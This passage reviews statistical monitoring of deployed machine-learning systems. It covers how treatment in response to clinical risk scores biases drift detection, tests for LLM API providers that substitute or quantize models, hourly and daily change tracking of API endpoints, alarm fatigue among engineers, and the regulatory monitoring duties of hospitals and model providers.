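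### When doctors act on the prediction

If a sepsis model gives 100 patients a 40% risk and doctors treat them all with antibiotics that prevent half of the cases, 20 patients develop sepsis instead of 40. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will then show the model overestimating risk, although the model was right and its warning helped. This apparent error grows as doctors trust the model more. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem for a model that predicts hospital readmission. Accuracy and AUROC are biased in that case unless the monitor adjusts for how likely each patient was to receive extra care.

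One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, but they mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate differs from that of all patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) prove in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that untreated patients suffice if the monitor tracks how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk. The result holds if either treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or any bias from selecting patients for treatment stays constant over time.

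Both assumptions can fail when doctors' habits change. Suppose half of the patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 40% look ill and have a true risk of 60%, while the other half look well and have a true risk of 20%. If doctors treat only those who look ill, 20% of the untreated patients develop sepsis. If doctors come to rely on the score and treat half of these patients regardless of how they look, the rate among untreated patients rises to 40%. This doubling triggers a false alarm, even though neither the patients nor the model has changed. Collecting more data on untreated patients cannot reveal the mistake.

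Heavy reliance on a model can also hide a real change. In one simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the risks shifted most among these patients. Few of them remained in the monitored group, so detection took much longer. Feng and colleagues mention withholding the model's recommendations for a random group of patients where that is ethical.

Feng and colleagues also replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea after an operation. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and excluded them. The monitor started in mid-December 2019 with a permitted false-alarm probability of 20% and raised an alarm in late 2020. Its statistic had begun to climb in May, which suggests a delay of about half a year, but the May date comes from the monitor's own chart and so doesn't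 measure the delay independently. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes, including new rules for giving the drugs, a different mix of patients, and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health.

The 20% limit on false alarms is proven only for large samples. In simulations, false alarms exceeded their target rate when the initial sample was small, and the nausea monitor began with 200 patients. A version of the model retrained after every ten patients set off no alarm, but its reference data were collected between July 2019 and October 2020 and so already included the apparent shift.

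### Language models behind an interface

Many companies use a language model through a provider's API and cannot inspect the model. The provider may replace it, store its weights less precisely to save money (quantization), or change its hidden instructions. For the user, each of these changes P(Y | X), the distribution of answers Y given a prompt X.

Unlike a hospital, an auditor of such an interface can choose the inputs. If she always sends the same prompts, their distribution cannot shift, so a lasting change in the answers must come from the provider's system. She can also fix the number of requests beforehand and send them separately in random order, which brings the answers close to independent draws. But she cannot make the provider generate every answer afresh, and if it reuses stored answers, she may learn no more from ten requests than from one. She also has to trust the provider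 to use the settings she asks for and to treat her prompts like any others.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an API's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. Their statistic is again a maximum mean discrepancy, based on counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or word fragment. If answers from the same source agree clearly more often than answers from different sources, the two distributions differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%.

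Providers may legitimately run the same model at either of two common levels of precision, so Gao and colleagues tested each API against both and reported a difference only if both tests found one. If the provider is honest, one of the two tests compares the API with the version it is running, so the false-alarm probability is still at most α, though this rule misses more real differences.

They applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. All were supposed to serve one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven failed. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the published weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A pass proves less than a failure. Together.ai, which disclosed that it used quantization, passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of that company, as the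 paper discloses.)

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, applied the same test to three resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting the source of that access. At a 5% significance level, the test found a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance. On endpoints they set up with known models, the test flagged 4.7% of the honest cases, close to the nominal rate, and missed 18.7% of the substitutions. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, which could be another model or different settings.

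A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model on only some requests. If it does so for a share ρ of requests, the difference between the two distributions of answers is multiplied by ρ, and the squared distance that the test estimates is multiplied by ρ². The random error in that estimate is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so an auditor needs roughly 1/ρ² times as many answers as for full substitution, or 100 times as many when the share is 10%. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher detection rates than the older test for the same number of requests, including under partial substitution.

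Recent audit methods differ in what they count as a change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether the share of substituted requests is zero, with stated probabilities of a false alarm and a miss. It does not try to detect different temperatures (how randomly the model picks its words), because they bring the provider no extra profit. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that honest providers do choose different temperatures and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, so an audit with a single reference copy can mistake these choices for fraud. To avoid this, the null hypothesis has to include every legitimate way of running the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the risk that a provider may recognise some test prompts and answer only those with the advertised model. It tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values, so a few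 revealing prompts can be enough to detect substitution.

### Watching an interface over time

These audits compare an API with a reference at one point in time. To monitor APIs continuously, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent the letter "x" every hour and recorded the log-probabilities returned for the first token of the answer. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing changes, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. The monitor compares the averages of two successive sets of 24 readings. Each set covers a whole day, so averaging should cancel much of any daily cycle.

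Their observations total 42.8 years across all endpoints, or about 375,000 hourly tests. An ordinary test at a 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers instead flagged a change only when the difference exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was above a fixed minimum. This left 37 suspected changes, two of which also appeared in a second version of the same endpoint. The rule has no proven false-alarm rate, and no provider confirmed a change. Two providers did not reply to the researchers' questions, and two declined to share details.

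*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the text of a model's answers. It avoids log-probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned them, and access can disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests for a single token for some models on that marketplace. The method looks for prompts where the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two, and even a tiny change in the weights can make it settle on one.

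A single check of this kind is weak because an unchanged model that chooses evenly between two words will give three identical answers 25% of the time. In the field, the researchers took three answers to each of up to five prompts every day. They counted a change only if the average difference from the reference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This rule filters out brief flukes, but it also misses real faults that the provider repairs within four days.

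| Study | Reference | Answers per check | Endpoints with a suspected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Published weights | 200 or 250 | 11 of 31 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Same endpoint, previous 24 readings | 24 | 29 of 189, in over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Same endpoint at the start | Up to 15 | 8 of 53, in 23 days |

The last two rows do not show that changes became more frequent, because the endpoints, the methods and the thresholds all differed.

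### Alarm fatigue and monitoring duties

False alarms were the most common complaint in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with engineers who run models in production. Some teams had silenced alerts, and one engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. False alarms were hardest on people on call, who had to judge alerts about systems they did not know well. Some teams had set limits for each variable by hand, but could not keep them up to date after the employees who understood them left. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, also found reports of alarm fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds.

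Even a fairly good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because real changes are rare. Suppose a team runs 100 models, each with one real change a year and a daily test that has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the tests catch every change, the team gets about 100 true alarms a year and 365 false ones, so about 78% are false. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) adds that drift alarms compete for attention with warnings about data quality, fairness and security, and seldom show which part of the system is at fault.

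Monitors on large systems have the opposite problem to the X-ray detector with its 500 images, because they flag real differences that rarely matter. With a million cases a day and a much larger reference sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at a 5% level detects a gap of 0.14 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists excessive sensitivity at production scale among the problems that need more research, along with linking a detected shift to its effect on the business. None of these reviews and surveys gives measured false-alarm rates for the monitors that teams use, so the complaints show that the problem is common, but not how large it is.

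Regulators ask for monitoring without saying how reliable it must be. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and European authorities stress continued monitoring but specify no method for detecting a decline in performance. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, a duty that now begins in December 2027, but it sets no maximum false-alarm probability or detection delay. Practice varies as a result. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology often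 consists of informal user feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

### Changes that nobody notices

Some changes that monitors miss are discovered in other ways. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Under the 1/ρ² rule, a test like that of Gao and colleagues would need about 39 times as many answers to detect a fault in 16% of requests as to detect the same fault in all of them. Smaller or shorter faults may never be recorded.

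The same researchers flagged eight changes in their 23 days of monitoring. A public changelog directly confirmed one, in which the provider had replaced a model with an entirely different and larger one. Two others may be related to another entry in that changelog. The share of correct alarms could therefore be anywhere from one in eight to all eight. Confirmed alarms are also a selected sample, because providers are more likely to announce a replacement than a small adjustment. A detection delay calculated from confirmed cases alone would therefore probably be too short.

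Hospital cases have similar gaps. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions that a widely used sepsis alarm had to be switched off during the pandemic because it did not work properly after the patient population changed. The review does not say whether a drift monitor or the staff noticed the problem. Researchers chose to study COVID-19 because everybody already knew it had happened, so it is also a selected case.

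Random checks can reveal errors that drift monitors miss. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers a system that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, so there is no second reading to compare with the system's. Reports of harm are unlikely to make up for this, because users of medical devices seldom file them. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system labels normal. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the error rate among such X-rays is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit holds whether or not a monitor has raised an alarm, but it applies only to the period from which the 300 came.
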